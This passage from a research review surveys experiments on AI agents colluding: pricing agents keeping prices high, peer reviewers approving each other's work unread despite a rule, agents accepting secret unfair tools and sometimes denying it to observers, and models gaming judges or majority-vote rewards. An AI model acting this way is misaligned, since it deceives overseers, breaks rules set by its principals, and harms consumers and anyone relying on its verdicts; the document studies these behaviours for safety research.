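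Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the missed opportunities to the way exploration fades. Towards the end of training, sellers keep seeing the same few situations, so most of the table still contains rough estimates. More possible prices should make this worse, and they found that going from 15 to 100 prices lowered the index from 0.64 to 0.24. Calvano and colleagues reported a profit gain of 70 per cent with 100 prices, whereas an index of 0.24 corresponds to only about 37 per cent. The difference may be because Calvano and colleagues let their sellers learn until the policies stopped changing, while the audit stopped after two million rounds.

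The evidence on exploration is mixed. Abada and Lambin attribute seemingly collusive prices to too little exploration, but in the original experiment, sellers that explored for longer tended to earn more. With three sellers, more exploration and a lower learning rate raised the profit gain from 64 to about 75 per cent. These findings may be compatible if timing matters. Early exploration could help sellers find a profitable pattern, but they would have to keep exploring after prices settled to learn that undercutting can pay.

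How sellers update their tables also affects prices. John Asker and co-authors obtained competitive prices from algorithms that updated their estimates for prices they had not charged as well as for those they had. Those algorithms maximized only current-round profit, so the result may not hold for patient sellers.

Calvano and colleagues varied the market as well, usually one feature at a time:

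| Change to the market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Large random shifts in demand | 70% |
| One seller with a quarter of the other's costs | 71% |
| A seller that enters and leaves at random | under 60% |
| Identical products, so that the cheapest seller gets every customer | over 77% |

None of these changes brought prices close to the competitive level. Random entry and exit weakened the response to undercutting the most, and made price cuts profitable in a sizeable share of cases. Short-sighted or memoryless sellers came closest to competing, but this may not hold in other markets. In simulations by Waltman and Kaymak, where sellers chose quantities instead of prices, short-sighted sellers without memory restricted output even more than patient ones, though they could not have been using punishment to sustain high prices.

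### Language models as sellers

Q-learning is slow because each round updates only one entry. In one typical setting, the sellers took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, or about eight years at five minutes a round. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulation first, but the experiments with new partners suggest that this would do little to help it collude with an unfamiliar rival. A language model can start setting prices immediately, without such training.

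Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 agents in the same two-seller market for 300 rounds. Their prompts told each agent, in everyday language, to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The prompts did not mention retaliation or price wars, give the formula for demand, or reveal that the rival was also a computer program. Each agent could see past prices and its own sales, and wrote itself short notes from round to round.

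The agents soon charged prices above the competitive level. How far above depended on a few lines in the prompt. When the prompt included repeated instructions to focus on long-run profit, profits came close to the monopoly level. Prices and profits were lower, though still above the competitive level, with a prompt that included a statement that a lower price could increase sales. In an August 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues report that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning, and for markets with random noise, unequal demand or different pricing algorithms.

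Agents given the first prompt wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether these concerns affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned a simulation to an earlier point and replaced the agent's reasoning with a passage from another session that advised against price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that such reasoning raises prices, but it does not show that a price cut would have led to a price war.

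Fish and colleagues also found that agents tended to respond to low prices with low prices of their own for several rounds. This response weakened over time and was stronger under the first prompt. It resembles a punishment scheme, but so did the Q-learners' response to a forced price cut. To establish that it is one, we would also need to know whether an agent could have earned more with a better plan for undercutting.

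### Markets with different models

Competing firms may buy pricing software that runs on different models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated this with four sellers and inexpensive models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. The competitive price in this market is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The prompt, a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' first one, told each agent to maximise "cumulative profit over the long run". It also gave the number of firms, the unit cost and the permitted prices (0 to 5), and stated that the game would last an unknown number of rounds. Agents saw the last 20 rounds and their own notes from the previous round. They could not exchange messages, and Lee set their reasoning to the lowest available level.

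Lee ran each of eleven combinations 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds. A run counts as settled if at most five of those rounds included a price change.

| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
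| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

The four GPT sellers did badly because they usually charged too much. In 14 of 20 runs, their prices drifted well above the monopoly level, where many customers bought nothing. Overpricing also hurt the sellers in four of the Gemini runs, where all four agents opened at 3.00 and stayed there. They earned less than half the competitive profit, even though they described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Although these prices were above the competitive level, the sellers would have earned more by competing, so the result resembles the case of the 24-million-dollar textbook more than a cartel.

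Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The average profit gain was 31 per cent in mixed markets and 40 per cent in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two-model markets with Gemini tended to have higher profit gains than the average of their component markets. Lee attributes this to Gemini always opening at 3.00, which was higher than the other models' average opening price, and rarely adjusting its price after about 30 rounds. The market with one of each model was more competitive, and half its runs ended near the competitive price. But the evidence for individual mixtures is weak. On Lee's main test, none of the seven mixtures differed significantly from its component markets after correction for multiple comparisons. The profit gain for Gemini with GPT was 5 per cent in the first ten runs and 65 per cent in the second ten.

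Gemini sellers kept prices high, but DeepSeek sellers profited more from this when the two shared a market. Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79, and their profit gains were 59 and 87 per cent respectively. After round 30, Gemini sellers responded to a rival's new undercutting by lowering their own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude sellers did so 18 per cent of the time. Retaliation was therefore rare in the two models whose markets had the highest profits, and DeepSeek could profit from undercutting round after round. As with the Q-learners, prices seem to have stayed high because most sellers stopped trying different ones.

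The agents' notes did not reliably indicate how they priced. DeepSeek mentioned price wars in 53 per cent of rounds and Claude in only 4 per cent, and DeepSeek also used the word "collusion" or a related form most often. Yet four Claude sellers kept prices much higher than four DeepSeek sellers did. An agent may write about price wars because it is trying to avoid one or because it is in one. Fish and colleagues' experiment could distinguish these cases, but word counts cannot.

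### Auctions and private messages

In the markets described so far, sellers could communicate only through prices. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested the effect of letting them talk. Five buyers and five sellers, all language-model agents, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth 100 dollars to every buyer and 80 dollars to every seller. An automatic mechanism matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices and set each trade's price midway between the two. Using GPT-4.1 for the agents, the researchers ran ten sessions in which each seller could send the other sellers a message every round, and ten without these messages.

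With messages, asking prices stayed above 90 on average and moved closer together. Without them, sellers stopped asking for more than 90 after the first ten rounds. The effect on trade prices and profit is less certain because the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap. The average trade price was 90.52 with messages (88.06 to 92.87) and 87.71 without (86.18 to 89.69). Total profit was 451 with messages and 613 without. These figures imply roughly 40 trades with messages and 80 without, so the sellers may have lost more from missed sales than they gained from higher prices.

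Agrawal and colleagues treat 90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the two valuations. But with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price between 80 and 100 would clear this market. A price above 90 could therefore come from hard bargaining or collusion. The researchers also had another model score the sellers' reasoning for signs of coordination, and the scores were higher when sellers could send messages.

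Changing the prompt affected prices more than the messages did. When sellers received a note from their chief executive threatening to decommission them if profit margins were too low, the average trade price rose to 96.26 (95.84 to 96.60). A warning that a regulator was watching for collusion lowered it to 86.24, but with both the threat and the warning in the prompt, it was 96.16. The threat gave each seller its own reason to hold out for a high price, so the increase may not have come from coordination.

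The AI company Anthropic ran a more open-ended pricing experiment with its own models, described in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Between three and eight agents had the same wholesale costs, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When given a private channel, they began to coordinate almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Because this agreement is on record, coordination does not have to be inferred from prices.

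When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but sellers with identical costs may also match prices when they compete. The markup over cost would help distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic does not report it, the number of runs, or the full prompt. Similar agents do not always end up cooperating. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma described in the same publication, agents could communicate but all chose the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

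### Speed, partners and wording

Language models settle on prices far faster than Q-learners. Lee found that prices in markets with four Claude sellers usually stopped moving within 10 to 15 rounds, whereas Q-learners take hundreds of thousands. This speed makes collusion more plausible in real markets, where firms would not tolerate years of random prices. However, settling quickly also left some Gemini sellers stuck at a price that lost them money.

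A Q-learner colludes well only with the seller it trained with, at least until it has had time to learn again. Gemini and Claude sellers reached the highest profits in Lee's experiment without joint training for the game. But the choice of partner still mattered for language-model sellers. DeepSeek sellers had a profit gain of 24 per cent among themselves and 87 per cent alongside Gemini, while two GPT sellers were enough to keep most markets from settling. Swapping language-model sellers partway through a run, along with the notes they had written, would be a closer equivalent of the test with frozen Q-learners.

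Q-learners have no prompt, so their closest counterpart to wording is the set of numbers a designer chooses, such as the starting entries in the table. Calvano and colleagues found that the profit gain stayed above 70 per cent for every starting table they tried. Language models respond to differences that a firm might consider unimportant. Neves and Bussmann (2026) ran a two-seller market in English and in Portuguese and found that the language influenced the outcome. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, the prompt that repeated advice to focus on long-run profit brought profits close to the monopoly level. A manager might give a pricing agent this advice with no wish to collude, and nothing in it would look suspicious to a regulator.

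## Experiments with language models that check each other's work

Two language models that review each other's work can earn more by approving it unread, much as the pricing agents earned more by not competing. Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang (2026) studied this in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, using a game in which nobody tells the agents to break the rules. Luo and colleagues later used the same game and Shi and colleagues' published records to work out why the agents break the rules anyway. It is less clear that the agents' behavior should be called collusion.

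### The peer-verification game

Two agents, Alice and Bob, play ten episodes and remember all of them. Each episode goes as follows:

1. Each agent does its own task with software tools and saves an answer. A raw log records every call it makes to a tool.
2. The agents exchange messages for five rounds, with at most 200 characters per message.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work.
4. Both agents learn their reward and whether each verdict was right. Each then writes a private note that it can read in later episodes.

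In the code analysis task, an agent tests whether a Python function works as described. In the data search task, it answers a question by querying a database. The third task is extracting information from records.

An agent may accept its peer's work only if it has the complete raw log. But five messages hold about 1,000 characters in total, and a log typically has between 3,000 and 17,000. The agent therefore never receives the full log and can follow the rule only by rejecting the work.

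The reward does not depend on whether the agents follow the verdict policy. Both agents receive 10 points whenever either one's verdict on the other's work is correct, so each receives 0, 10 or 20 points per episode. The agents are prompted to maximise their total reward "while complying with the current verdict policy" and to use past episodes to improve later ones.

### One run

Luo and colleagues follow one agent through a run between two copies of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. In the first episode, the agent has no log to read, so it follows the rule and rejects its peer's work. The work was correct, and the agent learns that its verdict was wrong. After a few rejections with the same feedback, it concludes in a private note that a missing log is no reason to reject automatically. In the fourth episode it approves the peer's work. The feedback confirms this verdict,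 which earns both agents 10 points. The peer has come to the same conclusion, and for the rest of the run they approve each other's work without checking it. They earn 20 points in every episode where both have done their tasks correctly.

Another agent relented one episode earlier. In its note after the second episode, it called the log "impossible to transmit" and reinterpreted the rule as requiring sufficient evidence. It then accepted, citing, among other reasons, that earlier rejections had counted as wrong.

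Luo and colleagues ran ten such pairs. No pair accepted jointly in the first episode. Joint acceptance began between the second and sixth episodes. Three pairs then returned to rejection for an episode or two, but all ten accepted jointly in each of the last three episodes.

### Why accepting pays

Without the log, an agent must judge its peer's work almost entirely by how often the peer is right. If the peer's work is correct with probability *p*, accepting it earns 10*p* points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − *p*). Accepting is better whenever *p* is above a half. The Qwen agents solved 87 per cent of their tasks, so accepting would earn 8.7 points on average and rejecting 1.3.

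An agent that followed the rule would therefore learn in 87 per cent of episodes that its verdict was wrong. More capable agents would learn this more often, so the rule becomes harder to keep as the models improve.

A designer could add a penalty for accepting bad work. Luo and colleagues analyse a version in which a right verdict earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting bad work loses a further λ. The average rewards are then

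accept: *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − *p*) − *p*.

Rejecting is better only if λ is greater than (4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*). This threshold is about 11 at *p* = 0.87, 36 at *p* = 0.95 and 196 at *p* = 0.99, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. The rarer bad work becomes, the larger the penalty for each piece must be to outweigh the good work that a strict reviewer turns away. Luo and colleagues add that the right penalty depends on the task and the model, and that a very large one would let a few rare events dominate training.

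On the game's scale, where a right verdict is worth 10 points more than a wrong one, a λ of 11.4 corresponds to a penalty of about 57 points. This is also the break-even point for the principal. A company that valued verdicts as the game does would prefer accepting all work unchecked to rejecting all of it, unless it lost more than 57 points for each defect it accepted.

Peer prediction has a similar weakness because nobody compares the reviewers' reports with the truth, so reviewers can earn rewards for empty agreement. This game does compare each verdict with the truth, but reviewing still breaks down because "accept" is usually the right answer. The agents don't need to threaten each other, as sellers do under grim trigger, because each agent gains by accepting regardless of what its peer decides.

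### The notes that come first

The calculation leaves out any value an agent might place on obeying the rule. Agents did obey it at first, and before they stopped they nearly always wrote a private note that relaxed it. Luo and colleagues report that in Shi and colleagues' records, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote such a note before they first accepted without the log. Agents that had been rejecting switched to accepting in 63.8 per cent of cases after a relaxing note and in 11.4 per cent after any other note. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, all 100 agents wrote a relaxing note first, and the two rates were 97.2 per cent and zero.

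Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in their own runs. The agents relaxed the rule in 78 per cent of the notes they wrote after learning that a rejection was wrong. The chance that an agent gave in rose from 30 per cent after its first contradicted rejection to 83 per cent after its third.

This doesn't prove that the notes cause the acceptances, since the same feedback could produce both. Researchers could test this by replacing an agent's note with a different one, as Fish and colleagues did with the reasoning of pricing agents. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) deleted the notes of pairs that were already colluding, and most kept colluding, but by then the agents had other records of what had earned them points.

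### Ten models and three routes

Shi and colleagues tested ten models on 50 sequences of tasks each. Luo and colleagues report that 93.6 per cent of the runs included at least one episode in which both agents accepted without the log. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, this happened in 66 per cent of all episodes and became the norm in 79 per cent of runs. It counts as the norm if it begins with at least four episodes left and the pair departs from it no more than once after that.

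The table gives Luo and colleagues' figures for ten of the 50 sequences.

| Model | Episodes in which both accepted | Runs in which this became the norm | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 100% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 100% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 90% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 100% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 90% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 90% | 88.5% |
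| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 60% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 70% | 84% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 10% | 86% |

Every model solved at least 82 per cent of its tasks, so accepting had a far higher payoff than rejecting for all of them. The payoffs alone can't explain why Gemma mostly followed the rule and Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly didn't. The five models that solved the most tasks all accepted jointly in at least 68 per cent of episodes, as expected from the incentive analysis. But Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted jointly most often, even though only one model solved fewer tasks.

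The models also reached joint acceptance in different ways. Rzeczpospolita describes three:

- The agents negotiate openly. In 90 per cent of its runs, Gemini 3.7 Flash agreed in the chat that since the full log wouldn't fit, both should accept and collect the 20 points.
- One agent takes the risk and earns a reward, and the other then lowers its own standards. This was typical of GPT-5.6 Luna, at 62.5 per cent.
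- Both agents decide separately, without a word to each other, to disregard the rule. This was the usual route for Claude Opus 4.6, at 68 per cent.

Two of Shi and colleagues' variations on the game help explain the behaviour. Rzeczpospolita reports that collusion disappeared when the researchers erased the agents' memory, which fits the idea that agents learn it from accumulated feedback. When the researchers rewarded agents just for accepting, collusion between Gemini 3.7 Flash agents fell from 72 per cent to zero. This is surprising, because an agent that only maximised points would have accepted every time. Gemini seems to break the rule to give a verdict it judges accurate, but not for a reward unrelated to accuracy.

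### Whether this is collusion

The agents may be resolving a conflict between their reward and a rule they cannot satisfy. Cahyono, who reran a shorter version of the game with newer models, calls accepting a summary "a reasonable adaptation to a rule that cannot be followed". Strictly speaking, the agents could have followed the rule by rejecting everything, and the prompt told them to seek reward only within the rule. But they would then have learned in most episodes that their verdict was wrong, when they were supposed to be improving. A human reviewer in that position might also conclude that whoever wrote the rule had not foreseen the message limit.

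Some of Cahyono's results support this reading. Fifteen pairs of each of three models played ten episodes without any reward or feedback, and no pair accepted jointly. In a smaller test with one model, GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked agents that were already colluding whether the complete log had arrived. The partner lost 10 points if the agent truthfully answered "no". The agents had accepted in 50 of 60 verdicts, yet none of their 60 answers to the auditor was a lie. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for approval in return for an earlier approval, the agents accepted bad work in only 2 of 27 cases.

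The agents may not be acting jointly either. In the code-review example, pairing A with a reviewer that rejects everything was one way to test whether A's leniency was part of an exchange. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test, pairing an ordinary Qwen agent with a copy they had trained to insist on the log. The trained copy accepted work without the log in 8.5 per cent of its verdicts. The ordinary agent still did so in 69 per cent, compared with 72.5 per cent when paired with another ordinary agent. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the agent's leniency did not appear to depend on getting approvals back.

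Some pairs, however, explicitly agreed to collude. Cahyono examined how collusion began in 15 colluding pairs of each model and found an agreement in the chat in five pairs of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, four of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and none of GPT-6-Luna. One Gemini agent wrote, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". The incentive might have led these pairs to act the same way without an agreement, but two reviewers who agree to waive a rule and share the proceeds are colluding in the ordinary sense of the word.

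Private reasoning is weaker evidence of a shared plan. Rzeczpospolita quotes a Qwen3.8-27B agent that recognised its instructions required it to reject, decided they were only a guideline, and accepted to get the reward. The newspaper calls this premeditation. The agent did know it was breaking the rule, but it could have made the same decision with an unfamiliar peer that never replied.

The quality of the reviewing also counts against the charitable reading. If the agents had replaced an impossible standard of evidence with a workable one, they should have accepted good work and rejected bad work. The untrained Qwen model rejected only 25 per cent of defective work, averaged over the standard game and a version in which the log can get through. In the standard game, Luo and colleagues' figures imply that it rejected 5 of 26 defective pieces of work (19 per cent) and 50 of 174 correct ones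 (29 per cent), so its verdicts didn't help to tell good work from bad. The agents may have passed bad work unknowingly, because an agent that has made an honest mistake will send a confident summary, and there may be nothing in 1,000 characters to reveal the mistake.

In the version with room for the log, the rule could be followed, yet 47.5 per cent of the untrained model's verdicts were still acceptances without the complete log. In some of these cases the log had arrived with small differences in formatting, but the figure was still 35 per cent on a more lenient check. So the impossibility of following the rule cannot fully explain this model's behaviour. It may come closer to a full explanation for the three models that Cahyono tested, which rejected nearly all planted faults once complete logs could get through.

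The word "collusion" therefore fits some runs better than others. It suits most of the Gemini 3.7 Flash runs, where the agents made a deal. Where two Claude agents dropped the rule separately, "unverified acceptance" is more accurate because it doesn't imply that they acted together. The definition by Foxabbott and colleagues would cover neither case, because it requires a victim among the players and here both players gain. Anyone who relied on the verdicts would be equally misled in both cases.

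An experiment is a fairer test of agents' motives if it gives them an honest option. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes one in which coding agents could either cheat on a faulty test or report it. When the record of earlier work showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of agents broke the rule, compared with 4 per cent when the record held only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised the rate of rule-breaking from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see a cheat. Most of the agents that saw an accepted cheat broke a rule they could have followed honestly, so rule-breaking does not require an impossible rule. But they were copying a method that had worked, which they could do without any agreement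 with the teammate who devised it.

### Agents that accept a secret advantage

Agents in the verification game usually need several rounds of feedback before they break the rule. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Xijie Zeng and Frank Rudzicz tested whether agents would take an unfair advantage the first time they had the chance. Four agents play either a bluffing card game, in which each player can challenge the previous player's claims, or a text version of Cleanup. The researchers offer one agent a secret tool, either a private message channel or a supply of strategic hints, to share with a partner of its choice. They tell the agent explicitly that the tool is secret and unfair to the other players, and they don't penalize it for refusing. The tool becomes active only if the partner also agrees.

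Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 often acknowledged the unfairness as it accepted. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. Qwen always accepted tools that were open to every player on equal terms. Claude refused those too, so its refusals may have had little to do with fairness.

Both refusals depended on the wording. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same secret tools neutrally, without calling them unfair, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49 per cent of the time. Qwen accepted the channel 58 per cent of the time and the hints 90 per cent of the time. Wording that raised ethical concerns cut acceptance among the larger models to between 0 and 16 per cent. The source of the offer also affected some models' acceptance. GPT-4.1 accepted the channel only about half the time when the offer no longer came from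 the game's designer, perhaps because it had treated the designer's offer as permission.

The instruction to win explains part of the result. Without it, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14 per cent of the time instead of always, though it still accepted every offer of the channel. All eight open models accepted or refused exactly as before.

Zeng and Rudzicz then let four small open models play with the tools. In the card game, players with a private channel challenged others' claims 31 per cent of the time, down from 98 per cent, and their scores rose from about 10 to 32 points a game. Nearly three-quarters of their messages included a pact not to challenge each other. The agents wrote these pacts themselves, but the hints were explicit instructions to the partners not to challenge each other, so results with the hints are weaker evidence of what agents do on their own.

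This is closer to collusion in the usual sense than most of what happens in the verification game. The partners agree to an alliance that harms the other two players. The agents don't need feedback to learn that the alliance benefits them, so a designer could not prevent it by removing misleading feedback. However, the researchers supplied the idea and the means, and a game about bluffing may make secret help seem like part of the game. The experiment measures whether agents accept an offer to collude, not how often they would seek one.

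Newer models were more selective when the offer described the tool as unfair. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the channel 6 per cent of the time and the hints 68 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused both. Claude Opus 5 always accepted the channel but never the hints. However, these three models and GPT-5.5 accepted every neutrally worded offer of the channel, at least when the prompt did not mention an outside evaluator.

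Zeng and Rudzicz also asked agents that had accepted a secret tool whether they had accepted it. In 456 reports, the agents denied it 72 times, and they kept the tool in 65 of those cases. Nearly all the denials came when the agent had read that the observer would see only its report and could not check the record. Under that condition, Sonnet 5 denied it every time, but it usually denied having accepted fair tools as well. The two OpenAI models sometimes denied accepting secret tools but never denied accepting fair ones, and Opus 5 always told the truth. Cahyono's colluding agents were honest with their auditor even though their partners lost points as a result. But those agents ran on a different model, and they had broken a rule that was impossible to satisfy, which may be easier to admit than a secret alliance.

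## Experiments that train or refine models on other models' scores

In the verification game, the feedback compared each verdict with the truth. Developers often have no correct answers to compare against, so they have a language model score another model's work, or its own. In refinement, the author model revises its text using the judge's scores and comments, while its weights (the numbers inside the model) stay the same. In training, developers use the scores to change the weights. Either process can raise the scores without improving the work.

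### Refinement without training

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested refinement on college application essays. One copy of GPT-3.5, the judge, graded an essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested changes. Another copy, the author, rewrote the essay, and the pair repeated this five times. The researchers started with 23 human-written essays and had three human graders score every version with the same rubric. No grader saw two versions from the same series of rewrites.

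The judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose and levelled off well above the humans' scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. Pan and colleagues call this divergence in-context reward hacking because it happens within a conversation, much as the agents in the verification game came to relax a rule through their own notes.

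A third copy of the model graded the essays without seeing the earlier drafts and comments, and its scores stayed close to the humans', so the conversation seems to have inflated the judge's scores. Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds each copy could see. The judge clearly overrated the essays when both copies saw the same number of rounds, even just one. When one copy saw one round and the other saw three, the gap between the judge's and the humans' scores was not statistically significant, although 23 essays per condition is too few to rule out a small gap. The researchers suspect that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way.

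GPT-4 overrated its essays less, and human scores for them rose in later rounds. A concurrent paper by Alexander Pan and co-authors examined a different problem, harm that the score does not measure. They report that a model that repeatedly rewrote tweets to attract more engagement also made them more toxic.

More recent systems have the same weakness. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a model that rewrote another agent's instructions to raise a judge's score. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, so the rewritten instructions made the agent open every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The judge's developers had tuned it on a subset of 15 directories until it agreed with human labels 80 per cent of the time, but on the full suite of 54 repositories agreement was only 51.9 per cent.

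Simply choosing the best of several drafts can have a similar effect. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then pick the one it judged best. With one program per problem, the model's approval rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points. With 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27 to 29 per cent. The extra programs mostly gave the model more chances to find a faulty one that looked right.

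### Rewarding the most common answer

A developer can also train a model without a judge, by rewarding agreement among its own answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each maths problem. Every solution with the most common final answer earned a reward of 1, and the others earned 0. A model that always gives the same answer earns the maximum, so this kind of reward can lead to empty agreement, as described in the section on peer scoring.

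Rewarding a model for matching the majority vote among its own answers can still help at first. If 60 per cent of its solutions to a problem reach the right answer and 40 per cent reach the same wrong one, the right answer will usually win the vote, and training will make it more common. If the percentages are reversed, training will usually make the wrong answer more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct.

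Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, and measured its accuracy on three other tests. Accuracy roughly doubled, about as fast as in a comparison run with true answers, and peaked after 400 to 600 training steps. Accuracy then collapsed just as the measured reward jumped, while the comparison run kept improving. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

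Another model kept reasoning sensibly after the reward had stopped tracking accuracy. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reproduces two answers that Qwen2.5-3B gave after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It did the same on a question about a spinning wheel. All its attempts ended in 0, so each one matched the majority and earned the full reward.

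### Why the majority can be a good teacher for a while

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation for the early gains. Each training step combines the adjustments from many questions, so mistakes do little harm if they push the model in unrelated directions. They compared the update from majority votes with the update from true answers using a cosine, which is 1 for updates in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. After they corrected for sampling noise, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error for all five models.

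To test the explanation, they corrupted about 20 per cent of the true labels on one model's answers. Random corruption left the cosine at about 1. When they corrupted the same share by a rule that favoured short answers, the cosine fell to 0.29. A moderate number of mistakes may therefore be harmless unless they have something in common, as they do when a model starts answering 0 to everything.

This evidence covers only the early part of training. Wilson and colleagues trained one model for 20 steps of 256 questions each, or about 5,100 questions, whereas Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after 6,400 to 9,600. Even in the shorter run, the gap between measured reward and accuracy grew from 9 to 15 percentage points, while it stayed at 9 to 10 in a run with true answers. On a standard test of 500 problems, the accuracy of the model's majority answer rose from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent after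 training with majority votes and to 84.5 per cent after training with true answers.

### Preventing the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tested three safeguards on the DAPO problems:

- **Early stopping.** They set aside 1 per cent of the problems, with true answers, and stopped training when accuracy on these peaked. Accuracy on the other tests was then close to its best. This saves the early gains but does not allow further progress.
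- **Fixed labels.** They took the majority answers from the original model and never updated them. Training became much more stable, with accuracy similar to that of the ordinary method.
- **Easier problems.** They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. Accuracy did not collapse over three passes through the data and was comparable to that from training on the full set with true answers. Choosing the problems on which the model's answers agreed most worked too, and this requires no true answers.

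The evidence on fixed labels is mixed. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a frozen model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but reproduced far less of the training update that true answers would produce. Fixed labels may make training more stable but less effective, though the two experiments used different models and measures.

Other researchers have changed how the model votes. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also uses answers to a rephrased version of each question. Its voting accuracy stayed stable on three Qwen models, while that of ordinary majority voting fell sharply. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a method called TTRL-Guard that detects when correct answers are disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong answer becomes the majority. The survey notes that the reward in such methods still depends on the model's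 own answers.

### Gaming a judge that does not change

If the judge is a separate model with fixed weights, any gaming must come from the model being judged. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, using a small model that solved maths problems and earned a reward when a judge accepted its answer. Some judges accepted replies that contained only an opening brace or the words "Thought process:", even though they could see the correct answer.

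A model can learn such a trick only if it sometimes uses the trick and the judge rewards it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiplied the share of responses that used a trick by the share of problems on which the judge accepted it. For example, a trick that appears in 2 per cent of responses and is accepted 60 per cent of the time earns about three rewards in a training step of 256 responses. The model came to exploit a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs. The trick it exploited first always had the highest expected number of rewards at the start, but was the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those 12 runs.

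All 12 runs used hard problems. The training method compares eight responses to the same problem and gives each accepted response more weight when fewer are accepted. An accepted response gets a weight of about 2.5 if it is the only one the judge accepts, but about 0.5 if the judge accepts six. On a hard problem, a trick may be the only response the judge accepts, so the model learns a lot from it.

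Lyu and colleagues had planted the tricks in the model's earlier training, so these runs don't show how often models discover tricks on their own. The original model used one in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and three control runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation.

In four runs, the researchers made the judge reject one trick, but the model exploited another. A stricter judge that almost never accepted the tricks was not exploited in any run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) also reports no gaming of a judge whose scores were calibrated to the chance that an answer was right. Over 25,600 answers per run, the average reward never exceeded the true accuracy. However, Lyu and colleagues' runs had three times as many answers, so longer training might still reveal a weakness.

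### Training on a model's own verdicts

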